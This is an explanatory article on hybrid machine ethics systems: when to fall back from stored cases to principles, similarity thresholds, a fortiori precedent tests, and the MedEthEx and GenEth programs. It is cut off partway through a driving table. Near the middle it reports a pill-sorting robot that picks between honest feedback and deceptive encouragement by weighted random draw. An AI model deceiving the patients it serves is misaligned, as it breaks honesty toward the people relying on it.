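# Falling back from cases to explicit principles in hybrid machine ethics systems

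## Cases, principles and why a system would need both

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to build moral considerations into machines' choices. Much of the field concerns where a machine's verdict on a new situation should come from. One source is precedent, where the system stores situations that people have judged and copies the verdict from one similar to the new situation. The other is a general principle, such as "prevent harm", which the system applies to the new situation. Hybrid systems use both, and many use principles only when no precedent fits.

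A *case* is a description of a situation together with the judgment people gave on it. The *case base* is the stored collection of cases that a system can consult. A *match* is a stored case that the system treats as similar enough to a new situation to settle it. A *principle* is a general statement that gives a verdict based on a situation's features, without naming any particular case. The *fallback* is the system's step from cases to a principle when it finds no match.

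### A patient refuses her medicine

A robot reminds a patient to take her medicine when it is due, and she refuses. The robot can notify an overseer, such as her doctor, or accept her refusal. In *GENETH* (2013), Anderson and Anderson work through four versions of this case, each with an ethicist's verdict.

| What the medicine would do | How the patient responds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent harm that a missed dose would cause | Refuses | Notify |
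| Bring a small benefit, such as more comfort | Does not want it | Do not notify |
| Bring a considerable benefit, such as an end to debilitating symptoms | Does not want it | Notify |
| Bring a small benefit | Gives no response at all | Notify |

Suppose the case base contains only these four cases, and a new patient refuses a tablet that would help her sleep slightly better. A robot deciding from cases compares her refusal with the stored cases, finds the second row closest, and does not notify. It can do this without any explanation of why a little comfort counts for less than a refusal.

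Deciding from a principle takes more steps. The robot first lists the duties each action would serve. Notifying serves the duties to prevent harm and to secure benefit, while keeping quiet serves the duty to respect the patient's autonomy, meaning her right to decide about her own treatment. Here no harm is expected, the benefit is small and the refusal is clear, so autonomy takes priority and the robot keeps quiet. The verdict is the same, but this time somebody had to decide in advance how much benefit would outweigh a refusal.

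The fourth row shows how both methods can fail. If it is removed from the case base and the robot describes every refusal only in terms of harm, benefit and autonomy, a patient who says nothing about a tablet of small benefit looks exactly like the patient in the second row. Matching and weighing then both give "do not notify". The ethicist's verdict was to notify, because the overseer needs to know that the patient is not responding. The error comes from the robot's description, which both methods rely on and which cannot record a lack of response.

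### Reasoning from agreed cases

Casuistry, or moral reasoning by precedent, is much older than computers. Anderson and Anderson define it as the branch of applied ethics that sets principles aside and answers a new dilemma by drawing parallels with earlier ones on which people agree. It relies on paradigms, which are cases whose verdicts hardly anyone disputes. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen (1991) describes how the casuist places a new case in a series of similar ones, so that its similarities to the paradigm and differences from it determine the judgment.

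Bioethics returned to casuistry after a period of confidence in general principles. According to Beauchamp, who co-wrote the best-known set of such principles, critics began to attack the principle-based approach aggressively in the mid-1980s, and a revived casuistry was among the alternatives they proposed. Arras's *Principles and Particularity* (1994) explains why an even more ambitious project, applying whole moral theories to hospital problems, had failed. An ethicist could report what a Kantian, a utilitarian and a natural rights theorist would each do, but this is little use to a nurse who has not chosen among them. Or the ethicist could first try to prove one theory correct, which philosophers have argued about for more than two thousand years without agreement. Even if utilitarianism prevailed, utilitarians would still disagree about what utility is and how to measure it.

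People who will never settle those questions can still agree that the robot should report a refusal that will injure the patient. A case base needs only this kind of agreement about particular cases. It also makes decisions easy to inspect, because the system can show the earlier case whose verdict it copied.

A system that relies only on cases will run short of them. Ten yes-or-no features already allow 1,024 different situations, and no panel of ethicists is going to judge them all. Anderson and Anderson say that an exhaustive list of instances will probably be difficult or impossible to write for a large set of actions, and that the alternative is to define the better action by rule. Casuistry can also respond to situations without precedent, since Jonsen allows unprecedented circumstances to turn a marginal case into a new paradigm. But this takes a person with practical judgment, and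 a robot at a bedside at night may not have one available.

Stored cases also lack detail. Arras complains that the case studies of early bioethics rarely ran beyond a few paragraphs. His example is a hospital patient with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis who insists on wandering the corridors. The sketch presents a neat conflict between liberty and public health but includes almost no detail about the man. A machine's case, reduced to a handful of features, has even less detail, and an omitted feature can change the verdict. In four experiments with 2,150 participants in all, Laakasuo and colleagues used vignettes in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants were more accepting of the forced medication when the nurse was human than when the nurse was a robot. If that holds generally, a case base built from judgments on human nurses could lead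 a robot to the wrong verdict even where every recorded feature matches. *Getting Down to Cases*, a critical chapter on modern casuistry, also finds problems in how the method decides which cases are morally significant and how it handles indeterminacy and consensus.

### Duties that a stronger duty can override

The classic account of reasoning from several principles at once comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who denied in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that any single characteristic makes all right acts right. In his view, a promise, a past wrong and a service received each give a different reason to act, and none of these reasons reduces to the others. He listed seven duties: keeping promises, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He thought the duty not to injure was more binding than the duty to do good.

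Ross called these *prima facie* duties. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that would make the act one's actual duty if no other morally significant feature were present. Ross's example is a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, which one may rightly break to prevent a serious accident. The promise still counts for something afterwards, so one feels compunction about breaking it and should make up for it to the friend somehow.

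Beauchamp and the philosopher James Childress added respect for autonomy, which is not among Ross's headings, to the medical version of the scheme. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* rests on autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (not harming) and justice, with no fixed order of priority. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) read the addition as a sign that medicine was moving away from paternalism.

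The great advantage of duties like these is that they apply to new situations. "Prevent harm" covers even a drug that nobody has invented yet. The Andersons' main argument in Scientific American was that designers cannot foresee every decision a robot might face, so the robot should be able to apply principles to new situations. They added that it could then cite those principles when somebody demands a justification.

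Reach is of little help when two duties conflict, as they nearly always do in the medication example. Ross wrote that in a conflict one studies the situation until one forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is the more pressing. In his example, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross held that the extra unit does not justify breaking the promise but that a much larger surplus would, though he named no figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* confirms that he believed there are no general rules for estimating how stringent one prima facie duty is against another. It also records the political philosopher John Rawls's complaint that a theory which stops there is "half a conception". Anderson and colleagues have the more practical worry that if intuition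 settles every conflict, people can rationalise whatever they felt like doing. The gap is more serious for a machine, because a program without a rule for weighing duties cannot return a verdict, whereas a person can still form an opinion.

Adopting a single principle would avoid conflict, and Anderson and colleagues tried that too. Their program Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, scores the pleasure or displeasure that an action would bring each person from +2 to −2, multiplies each score by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. It returns an answer for any situation a user can enter, although the answer is sometimes a tie. They still gave up the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. *Coverage*, the share of possible situations on which a system gives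 a verdict, is therefore much easier to achieve than verdicts that people would accept on reflection.

*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) defends the thesis that nobody can fully spell out how moral properties depend on nonmoral ones. A robot's principle attempts this on a small scale, since it derives a moral verdict from recorded facts. If the thesis is right, adding clauses to such a principle may reduce its errors but will never guarantee that none remain.

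### Which part goes first

Hybrid systems combine cases and principles because the two fail in different situations, but how to combine them is less obvious. Arras found bioethicists ambiguous on the point. On one view, principles determine the judgments on cases. On another, they merely summarise judgments already made, and on a third, principles and judgments keep reshaping each other. A programmer can't leave this ambiguous, because the system has to run its steps in some order.

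Some systems check cases first. The robot searches its case base, copies the verdict if it finds a match, and otherwise falls back on a principle. Other systems start with principles and treat cases as exceptions. The robot might follow the principle "notify the doctor of every refusal" unless a stored case, such as the one about comfort, overrides it.

The two arrangements agree about the sleeping tablet, but they differ over a refusal that is only moderately similar to a stored case. An example would be a patient refusing a tablet that would ease their pain noticeably but not end it. If the system consults cases first, a generous standard of similarity may let the comfort case settle the matter, and the robot keeps quiet. If it consults principles first, the designer has reason to read the exception narrowly, since widening it narrows the rule, and the robot notifies. The order of the steps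 therefore decides where the burden of proof lies and which errors are likely. A system that starts with cases is more likely to stretch precedents too far, while one that starts with principles is more likely to miss exceptions.

The remaining possibility is to use cases and principles together in a single decision. As Anderson and Anderson describe it, an early program by Bruce McLaren for professional engineering ethics predicts which stored principles and cases are relevant to a new dilemma, but makes no judgment of its own. A system that must act also needs a way to proceed when the relevant case favours one action and the relevant principle favours another.

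### Where the principle comes from

A system can fall back on a principle regardless of who or what produced it. An *induced principle* is one that a system learns from judged cases, as the Andersons' program GenEth does. A *written principle* is one that people state directly, for example in a *constitution*, a document of principles that developers use to train a language model or give it to consult. A principle can also be a *rule with exceptions*, which pairs a default verdict with the cases or conditions that set it aside. Such a rule gives a verdict in every case, but the verdict can be wrong if nobody thought to include a needed exception.

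The difference between written and induced principles matters when the robot meets a new kind of case. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic for an infection that does her no harm but endangers her frail husband. None of the four judged refusals involves a risk to anyone but the patient, so a careful system finds no match and falls back on its principles. The people who wrote "prevent harm to anyone in the household" had already thought about people like the husband, so their principle adds a consideration missing from the case base. An induced principle would lack that consideration, because its notion of harm comes from refusals in which only the patient was at risk.

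The central difficulty with falling back on an induced principle is that the system derives it from the same cases that have just failed to match. There is a reasonable argument that the principle can still help, because matching depends on overall resemblance, while a principle can pick out the few features that determined the earlier verdicts. It can therefore apply to refusals that resemble nothing in the case base. Ross held that we arrive at general principles this way. We see that keeping one promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another is, and eventually that keeping promises is prima facie right in general, much as a child works out from pairs of matches and pairs of balls that two and two make four.

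But Ross thought that particular acts teach us which considerations count, not a rule for weighing them, since whether an act is actually right depends on its whole nature. The robot lacks such a rule when harm, benefit and autonomy conflict, and an induced principle is supposed to provide one from a handful of verdicts. Anderson and Anderson themselves call the principle's verdicts on untested cases provisional. If nobody has ever judged a refusal like the one that endangers the husband, any verdict the principle gives on it must depend partly on the learning program's assumptions about how to generalise. The question is whether those assumptions help the system make moral judgments about new cases or only hide the lack of relevant cases to learn from.

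## How a system decides that no stored case fits

A hybrid system that checks stored cases first needs a test for when to fall back on its explicit principles. The usual test is to score every case for similarity to the new situation, take the highest-scoring one, and reject it if its score is below a threshold. The system applies its principles only after a rejection, so if it wrongly matches a situation to a case, it never applies them to that situation.

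### Scores and thresholds

The simplest score for yes-or-no features, as Nouwens, Borg and Prakken describe it in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, is the proportion of features on which two cases agree. A designer who thinks that some features matter more can give each feature i a weight wᵢ:

similarity = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the new situation and the stored case agree on feature i, and 0 if they differ. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the stored case counts as a match if the result reaches the threshold.

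Suppose the medication robot's only relevant case is the one about comfort, in which a patient refused a tablet and the verdict was not to notify. Now one patient refuses an ointment at night that would also bring slight comfort, and another refuses an antibiotic, which endangers only the patient's husband. The old verdict should apply to the ointment but should not settle the antibiotic case. The weights below are invented for illustration.

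| Feature | Weight | Ointment | Antibiotic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to the patient from a missed dose | 3 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Size of the benefit to the patient | 2 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Clear refusal | 2 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Risk to anyone else | 1 | Agrees | Differs |
| Form of the medicine | 1 | Differs | Agrees |
| Time of day | 1 | Differs | Agrees |
| Similarity to the stored case | | 0.8 | 0.9 |

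At a threshold of 0.95, the robot rejects the stored case both times, which is right for the antibiotic but a needless fallback for the ointment. At 0.75, it accepts the stored case both times, which is right for the ointment but a false match for the antibiotic. As a result, the robot keeps quiet about the infection and never applies a written principle about protecting the household. A compromise of 0.85 is worse than either threshold because the robot makes both errors.

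A false match is usually a more serious error than a needless fallback. The robot's log shows a precedent with a high score, so a person checking the log has no obvious reason to look further. If the robot falls back needlessly, the principle may well return the same verdict, and the main loss is that the robot can no longer cite a precedent.

If the designer raises the weight of risk to others from 1 to 4, the ointment scores 11/13 (about 0.85) and the antibiotic 9/13 (about 0.69), so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. But nothing in the stored case supports choosing 4 over 1, so the designer must already know that risk to others matters a lot.

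Some designs have no threshold. *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues) describes a robot that watches an older adult practise sorting pills and chooses between honest feedback and false encouragement. The robot acts on the nearest case in its case base, however distant that case is. This causes no visible problems in the implemented version, because the robot records only whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor and whether the person is calm or frustrated. These coarse descriptions allow only four situations, so a handful of cases can match every one exactly.

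### Two bombs in a restaurant

Even a carefully set threshold rests on the assumption that similar situations deserve similar verdicts. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) discusses two scenarios from a psychological study that violate this assumption. In both, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the first, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In the second, somebody could throw one guest onto the bomb, killing that guest but sparing the nine. Participants generally accepted the first action and rejected the second.

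Two situations are similar on the surface when they contain similar things, such as a bomb, a restaurant and nine guests. They are structurally similar when those things are related in similar ways, including what causes what. Research on analogy suggests that people mostly recall cases by surface similarity, although structural similarity is a better guide to what can be inferred from them. The two bomb scenarios are each other's closest surface match, and they also share much of their structure, since in both an action kills one person and saves nine. They differ in one relation, because the death on the patio is a side effect of getting rid of the bomb, while the death in the second scenario is the means by which the nine survive.

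A system that has stored only the patio case will therefore score it highly as a match for the second scenario and approve of throwing the guest. Raising the threshold does not help much, because a threshold strict enough to separate these two scenarios would also reject many good matches. Most useful precedents differ from the new situation by more than one relation.

Blass and Forbus instead catch such matches with a consistency check. Their program uses a similarity threshold only to decide which stored cases to merge. When it retrieves a case, it carries the facts behind the old solution over to the new situation and looks for contradictions. The solution to the patio case records that the death was not the means of saving the nine. In the second scenario that is false, so the program drops the match and tries the next one. If it runs out of candidates, it gives no answer. The check relies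 on hand-written rules that first determine whether the death in each scenario is a means or a side effect, so it cannot catch a difference that no rule was written to detect.

### Retrieval by embedding

Systems built on language models usually compare texts instead of hand-listed features. An embedding model converts each stored case into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training makes texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The system converts the new situation in the same way and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors a and b:

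cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system then includes the text of the few highest-scoring cases in the language model's input.

A request for the three nearest cases returns three cases even if none is relevant to the question, so the designer must set a minimum similarity score or ask the language model to judge whether the retrieved cases are relevant. Cosine scores run higher in some embedding models than in others, so a threshold tuned for one model can be far too lax for another. The only sound way to set the threshold is to collect situations that people have marked as covered or not covered by the case base and compare the scores of the two groups.

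The weights are also harder to correct in an embedding. In the ointment example, a designer could find "risk to anyone else" in the table and change its weight from 1 to 4. An embedding has no such entry, and mentioning a husband in half a sentence may hardly change the vector. The bomb scenarios share most of their words, so they would probably score as near neighbours.

Reading the retrieved cases gives the system a second chance to detect a poor match. MAC/FAC, the retrieval program that Blass and Forbus use, also works in two stages. The first quickly and coarsely compares lists of numbers that summarise what each case contains, and the second compares relations in up to three cases that the first returns. A language model that reads the patio case next to the new scenario might likewise detect that the death has become a means. But the second stage can only examine the cases that the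 first stage returns. If the first stage returns three cases about restaurant bombs and misses a structurally closer one about a runaway trolley, the language model will compare the new scenario with the wrong precedents.

### A test without a threshold

Research on legal precedent offers a stricter test that needs no score. The philosopher John Horty formalised it as the *result model* of precedent. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* sets out the details. Under this model, if a situation was strong enough to justify an outcome, any situation at least as strong in every respect justifies it too. A verdict that follows in this way is an *a fortiori verdict*.

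The test sorts the recorded facts of a case into factors, each favouring one side. A precedent's outcome must also apply to a new situation when the new situation has every factor for that outcome that the precedent had, and no factor against it that the precedent lacked. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the precedent's factors for and against its outcome, and N⁺ and N⁻ are the new situation's factors for and against the same outcome, the conditions are P⁺ ⊆ N⁺ and N⁻ ⊆ P⁻.

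Prakken's example concerns a plaintiff who accuses a defendant of misusing a trade secret.

| | Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First precedent | Defendant deceived the plaintiff; plaintiff took security measures | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Plaintiff |
| Second precedent | Defendant bribed an employee | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff told outsiders | Defendant |
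| New dispute | Defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff took security measures | Product can be reverse-engineered; plaintiff told outsiders | Open |

The first precedent does not force a win for the plaintiff, because the new dispute involves no deception and the defendant can point to reverse engineering. The second does not force a win for the defendant, because in the new dispute the information is not available elsewhere and the plaintiff has taken security measures, so the precedents leave the dispute open. The new dispute agrees with the second precedent on three of the six factors and with the first on two, so a system that counted agreements and used a threshold of one half would find for the defendant.

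If the defendant had deceived a plaintiff who took security measures but disclosed the information to outsiders, the first precedent would decide the case. The only difference would be that the information is not available elsewhere, which helps the plaintiff. That difference would still lower a similarity score.

The test handles both of the robot's refusals correctly. It ignores the form of the medicine and the time of day because they favour neither verdict, so the comfort case requires the robot to keep quiet about the ointment. The comfort case cannot settle the antibiotic, because the risk to the husband is a new reason to notify. The test also separates the bomb scenarios, provided the system records whether the death is a means. That fact counts against throwing the guest, so neither the approval of the patio throw nor the condemnation of throwing the guest carries over to the other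 scenario.

The test requires somebody to specify which way every factor points. It also treats factors as independent, even though they sometimes interact. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, repeat an old example in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging but may together be a reason to go. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, answer a similar example by treating "hot and wet" as a third factor. This works only for combinations that the designer thought of. Neither this test nor a similarity score can detect a consideration that the description leaves out.

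Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case base complete when it forces an outcome in every possible situation, and they prove that some domains cannot have a complete one. In their example, judges label offenders as high or low risk, and youth and prior offences both point towards high risk. For any finite collection of such judgments, there could be a person who is older than everyone labelled high risk and has more prior offences than everyone labelled low risk. No precedent settles this person's label. Adding cases can settle it, but another such person will always be possible, so a system that must decide every situation in such a domain needs something besides a fortiori verdicts.

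Storing reasons along with verdicts narrows the gap. Horty and Bench-Capon develop a *reason model*, in which a precedent also records which factors the court considered sufficient for its decision. If the court in the first trade-secret precedent held that deception alone outweighed the defendant's two points, the precedent would also cover a plaintiff who took no security measures. The stored reason works like a small principle attached to a case, and it covers more cases than the verdict alone. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, suggests this model as a way for AI systems to acquire norms, as a middle course between writing them by hand and learning them from data.

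### How the tests fare on real decisions

The a fortiori test also assumes that the people who judged the cases were consistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a court finds for a defendant whose position is weaker than that of an earlier defendant who lost. A new case can then be at least as strong for the plaintiff as the earlier case and at least as strong for the defendant as the later one, so the precedents force both outcomes. This conflict between applicable precedents calls for a different response from a gap, where nobody has judged a case that is close enough.

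Real data can be severely inconsistent. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the test to 5,873 records of American offenders, labelled by whether the person reoffended within two years, and found that only 8 per cent of the records were consistent with the rest. The record of one 23-year-old man who had 11 prior offences and did not reoffend forced the same outcome on 4,036 records, including 1,765 for people who did reoffend. Their explanation is that reoffending is an event, and events do not follow precedent. When they relabelled a simplified version of the data with a sensible rule for assessing risk, the inconsistency disappeared. Moral verdicts are judgments, so they should be more like the relabelled data, but only if the people giving them apply roughly the same standards.

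Nouwens and colleagues compared the a fortiori test with similarity on decisions by medical experts at the Dutch driving-licence authority about whether applicants were fit to drive. They predicted 7,630 of these decisions from the authority's other files. Predictions copied from the most similar case, with no threshold, matched the experts' decisions 91.8 per cent of the time.

The precedents forced a single verdict in only 2,926 of the test cases. According to the paper's tables, that verdict agreed with the experts in 2,742 of them, or 94 per cent. For the other 4,704 cases, a combined system used the most similar case and agreed with the experts about 90 per cent of the time. Free-text entries had ruled out the a fortiori test for 2,657 of these, where agreement was 86.3 per cent. In the remaining 2,047, the precedents forced neither outcome or both, and agreement was, by subtraction,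 about 94 per cent, as high as in the forced cases.

In this data, then, the lack of a forced verdict did not reliably predict that the nearest case would mislead, partly because only 54.5 per cent of the cases that the a fortiori test could handle were consistent. But the figures are weak evidence that similarity works for new kinds of case. The researchers drew the test cases at random from the same files as the precedents, so few applicants can have been unlike anyone the experts had seen before. A fair test of the trigger would leave a whole kind of situation out of the precedents, such as every refusal that endangers a third party, and count how often the system detected that no precedent fitted.

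### Abstaining, asking and falling back

A system that finds no matching case can fall back on a principle, abstain, or refer the situation to a person.

Abstaining often has the same effect as choosing one of the options, even though it sounds cautious. If the medication robot reaches no verdict and does nothing, the doctor receives no notification, just as if the robot had decided not to send one. Nouwens and colleagues measured the errors that fixed defaults of this kind produce. One version of their system answered "fit to drive" whenever the precedents did not force a single verdict, and it passed 2,186 people whom the experts had found unfit. The opposite default rejected 2,702 people whom the experts had found fit. Overall agreement fell to 69.6 per cent with the first default and 63.9 per cent with the second.

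Referral avoids the arbitrary default, but people must then decide the referred cases. Under the a fortiori test, the Dutch authority's experts would still have had to decide 4,704 of the 7,630 cases, or 62 per cent. An authority with a medical staff might accept that workload. A fallback is most useful where no such staff is available, as with a robot at a bedside at night.

The system can reduce the burden by asking for a missing fact instead of a verdict. *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) uses a classifier that decides for or against a suspicious web shop, or returns "undecided". When some facts about a shop are unknown, the system checks every way of filling them in. If the result is always the same, nobody needs to investigate further. In one example, a shop has no trustmark and six complaints,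 and investigators do not yet know whether it has a terms and conditions page or a fake payment option. If the payment option is fake, the classifier will decide against the shop whether or not the page exists, so investigators should check the payment option first. If it is genuine, the shop remains undecided and a person has to judge it. The later *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* continues this work. The medication robot could use the same method to check whether anyone else in the house is ill before asking the doctor a moral question.

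When a person judges a referred situation, the system can add the verdict to its case base and use it to settle similar situations later. Hunt and Miles (1994), in *Hybrid case-based reasoning*, describe a heart-disease program called CASEY that does something similar. When CASEY has no past case, it works out a diagnosis from a causal model of the disease and stores the explanation for future use. Later tests can expose a wrong diagnosis in medicine, but a moral system that copied this design would fill its case base with verdicts that no person had given and later match new situations to them as precedents. The system should at least label these verdicts until somebody has reviewed them.

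Disagreement among ethicists is also a reason to refer a situation, however well it matches a stored case. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They expect this to rule out fewer decisions than one might fear, because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. A similarity score cannot enforce this restriction, because a new situation can match a stored case perfectly even if the ethicists who judged that case were split. If the case base keeps only the majority verdict, the system has no record of the split.

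The pill-sorting robot does keep such a record, but uses it differently. Chen and colleagues surveyed 100 members of the public and received valid answers from 22 ethics experts, then stored the results as probabilities for each action. The robot finds the nearest case, then chooses between honesty and deception by a weighted random draw. If the experts divide evenly over whether to deceive a frustrated patient, the robot will deceive about half the time. The Andersons see an even split as a reason to leave the decision to a person, and the stored probabilities would be enough to trigger that referral.

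## Learning a principle from judged cases: MedEthEx and GenEth

Anderson and colleagues built MedEthEx in the mid-2000s to advise health care workers. It learns how to weigh conflicting duties from a few cases on which ethicists agree. Its successor, GenEth, extends the method to other dilemmas and identifies the duties each one involves through a dialogue with an ethicist. Both programs are meant to produce a principle for deciding which duty prevails, which Ross said could not be had. A hybrid system could use such a principle as its fallback, but MedEthEx and GenEth apply it to every decision and rely on cases only to learn it and to justify its verdicts.

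### Four patients and eighteen possible cases

MedEthEx handles one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has rejected a treatment that a health care worker recommended, and the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The choice involves three duties: preventing harm, benefiting the patient and respecting the patient's autonomy. Anderson and colleagues rate how far each action violates or satisfies each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.

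Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. To refuse with full autonomy, the patient must understand the situation and be free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, and the benefit also has three levels. Combined with the two levels of autonomy, these give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

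The team trained the program on four of the cases, using verdicts from the work of bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. Each number in the table is a *duty differential*, a whole number that measures how much better or worse one action satisfies a duty than another. The table compares the right action with the wrong one.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
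| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
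| Simple surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

In the first row, trying again scores +2 for preventing harm and accepting scores −2, so accepting is worse by 4.

The team rejected the obvious kind of rule, which gives each duty a weight and adds up the results, as too inexpressive. Two of the patients show why. Let h, b and a be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2h + 2b > 2a, so h + b must be greater than a. The antibiotic verdict requires 3a > 4h + 4b, so a must be greater than h + b. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

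MedEthEx instead learns a list of alternative clauses. A clause sets a lower bound for every duty differential, and one action ranks above another if the differentials meet all the bounds in at least one clause. From the four patients the program learned four clauses:

| Clause | Harm at least | Benefit at least | Autonomy at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
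| 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

A bound of −4 excludes nothing, because no differential can be lower, so under clause 1 a fully autonomous refusal stands whatever the harm or lost benefit. Under clauses 3 and 4, the worker should challenge a less than fully autonomous refusal if accepting it would allow any harm or give up a large benefit. Under clause 2, such a refusal stands when less is at stake. The team takes this as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, since a moderate harm justifies another attempt but a moderate benefit does not.

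These clauses reproduce the four training verdicts and settle the other fourteen cases. Anderson and Anderson later reported that the principle agreed with a consensus of ethicists on all the cases it represented. Twelve of the fourteen verdicts follow a fortiori, because the new patient's differentials are at least as high as a training patient's on every duty. The other two cases concern refusals that risk harm, give up no benefit and are less than fully autonomous. No training case determines a verdict on them, and the team calls this sort of coverage "somewhat speculative".

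The method borrows from Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person repeatedly revises judgments on cases and general principles in light of each other. If an ethicist later rejects the principle's verdict on a case, that case goes into the training set and the program relearns the clauses.

### From a dilemma to a list of numbers

MedEthEx uses duties and scales that its designers chose in advance. GenEth starts with only a dilemma and two possible actions, and an ethicist enters cases one at a time. For each case, the ethicist names the ethically relevant *features* of the actions, such as harm, and rates how far each feature is present or absent. GenEth infers a *duty* to either minimise or maximise each feature. It records each action as a tuple, an ordered list with one number for each duty.

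In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson work through the medication robot's choice of whether to notify the overseer when a missed dose would harm the patient. Each action has a tuple of values, with harm first and autonomy second. Notifying is (1, −1) and not notifying is (−1, 1). Notifying is right, so GenEth subtracts the second tuple from the first and stores the case as (2, −2), which means that notifying does better by 2 on harm and worse by 2 on autonomy.

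The program then swaps the two actions to get (−2, 2) and stores this as a negative case, an example in which the first action is not the better one. Every judgment therefore gives it two training examples. Without the negative cases, it could satisfy every example by ranking every action above every other.

The principle has the same form as in MedEthEx. If Δd₁ to Δdₙ are the differentials for n duties, action a₁ ranks above action a₂ when

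(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Each bracket is one of the m clauses, and each v is a lower bound that the program learns. Lower bounds let the principle apply to new cases. A rule that required a differential of exactly 2 would cover the judged case but not a case with a differential of 1 or 3.

GenEth finds most of the duties when it encounters contradictions. Anderson and Anderson enter the four medication cases one by one. The first, in which a missed dose would cause harm, produces a duty to minimise harm. In the comfort case, the preferred action is to keep quiet, which lacks the feature "benefit", so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist does not confirm this, and the program changes it to a duty to maximise benefit.

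But now the preferred action satisfies no duty better than the alternative does. GenEth treats this as impossible, so it prompts the ethicist for another feature, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

The third patient would gain a considerable benefit. This case initially has the same numbers as the comfort case but the opposite verdict, so the program prompts the ethicist to change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. The ethicist widens the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. The case of the patient who gives no response causes another contradiction, which the ethicist resolves by adding a duty to maximise interaction. The final principle ranks notifying above not notifying if notifying scores better by at least 1 on harm, at least 1 on interaction or at least 3 on benefit. A fourth clause allows the robot to refrain from notifying when none of these considerations is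 strong enough.

This is a sensible way to discover what a description has left out, but it depends on which cases the ethicist thinks of. GenEth prompts the ethicist for cases in which the opposite action is right and for combinations of duties not yet in the principle. It cannot prompt for a feature that nobody has mentioned. For example, it could not have prompted for interaction before the ethicist entered the case of the unresponsive patient.

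### Raising the bounds

GenEth learns its clauses by *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. A learned rule is *complete* if it covers every positive example and *consistent* if it covers no negative one. Both terms refer only to the training cases, so this completeness is much weaker than the kind van Woerkom and colleagues studied.

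Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the algorithm on assisted driving, where an automated system must decide whether to take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The five duties are to prevent a collision, keep the car in its lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The differentials again compare the right action with the wrong one.

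| Case | Situation | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
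| 4 | Driver brakes for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead and cannot change lanes | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

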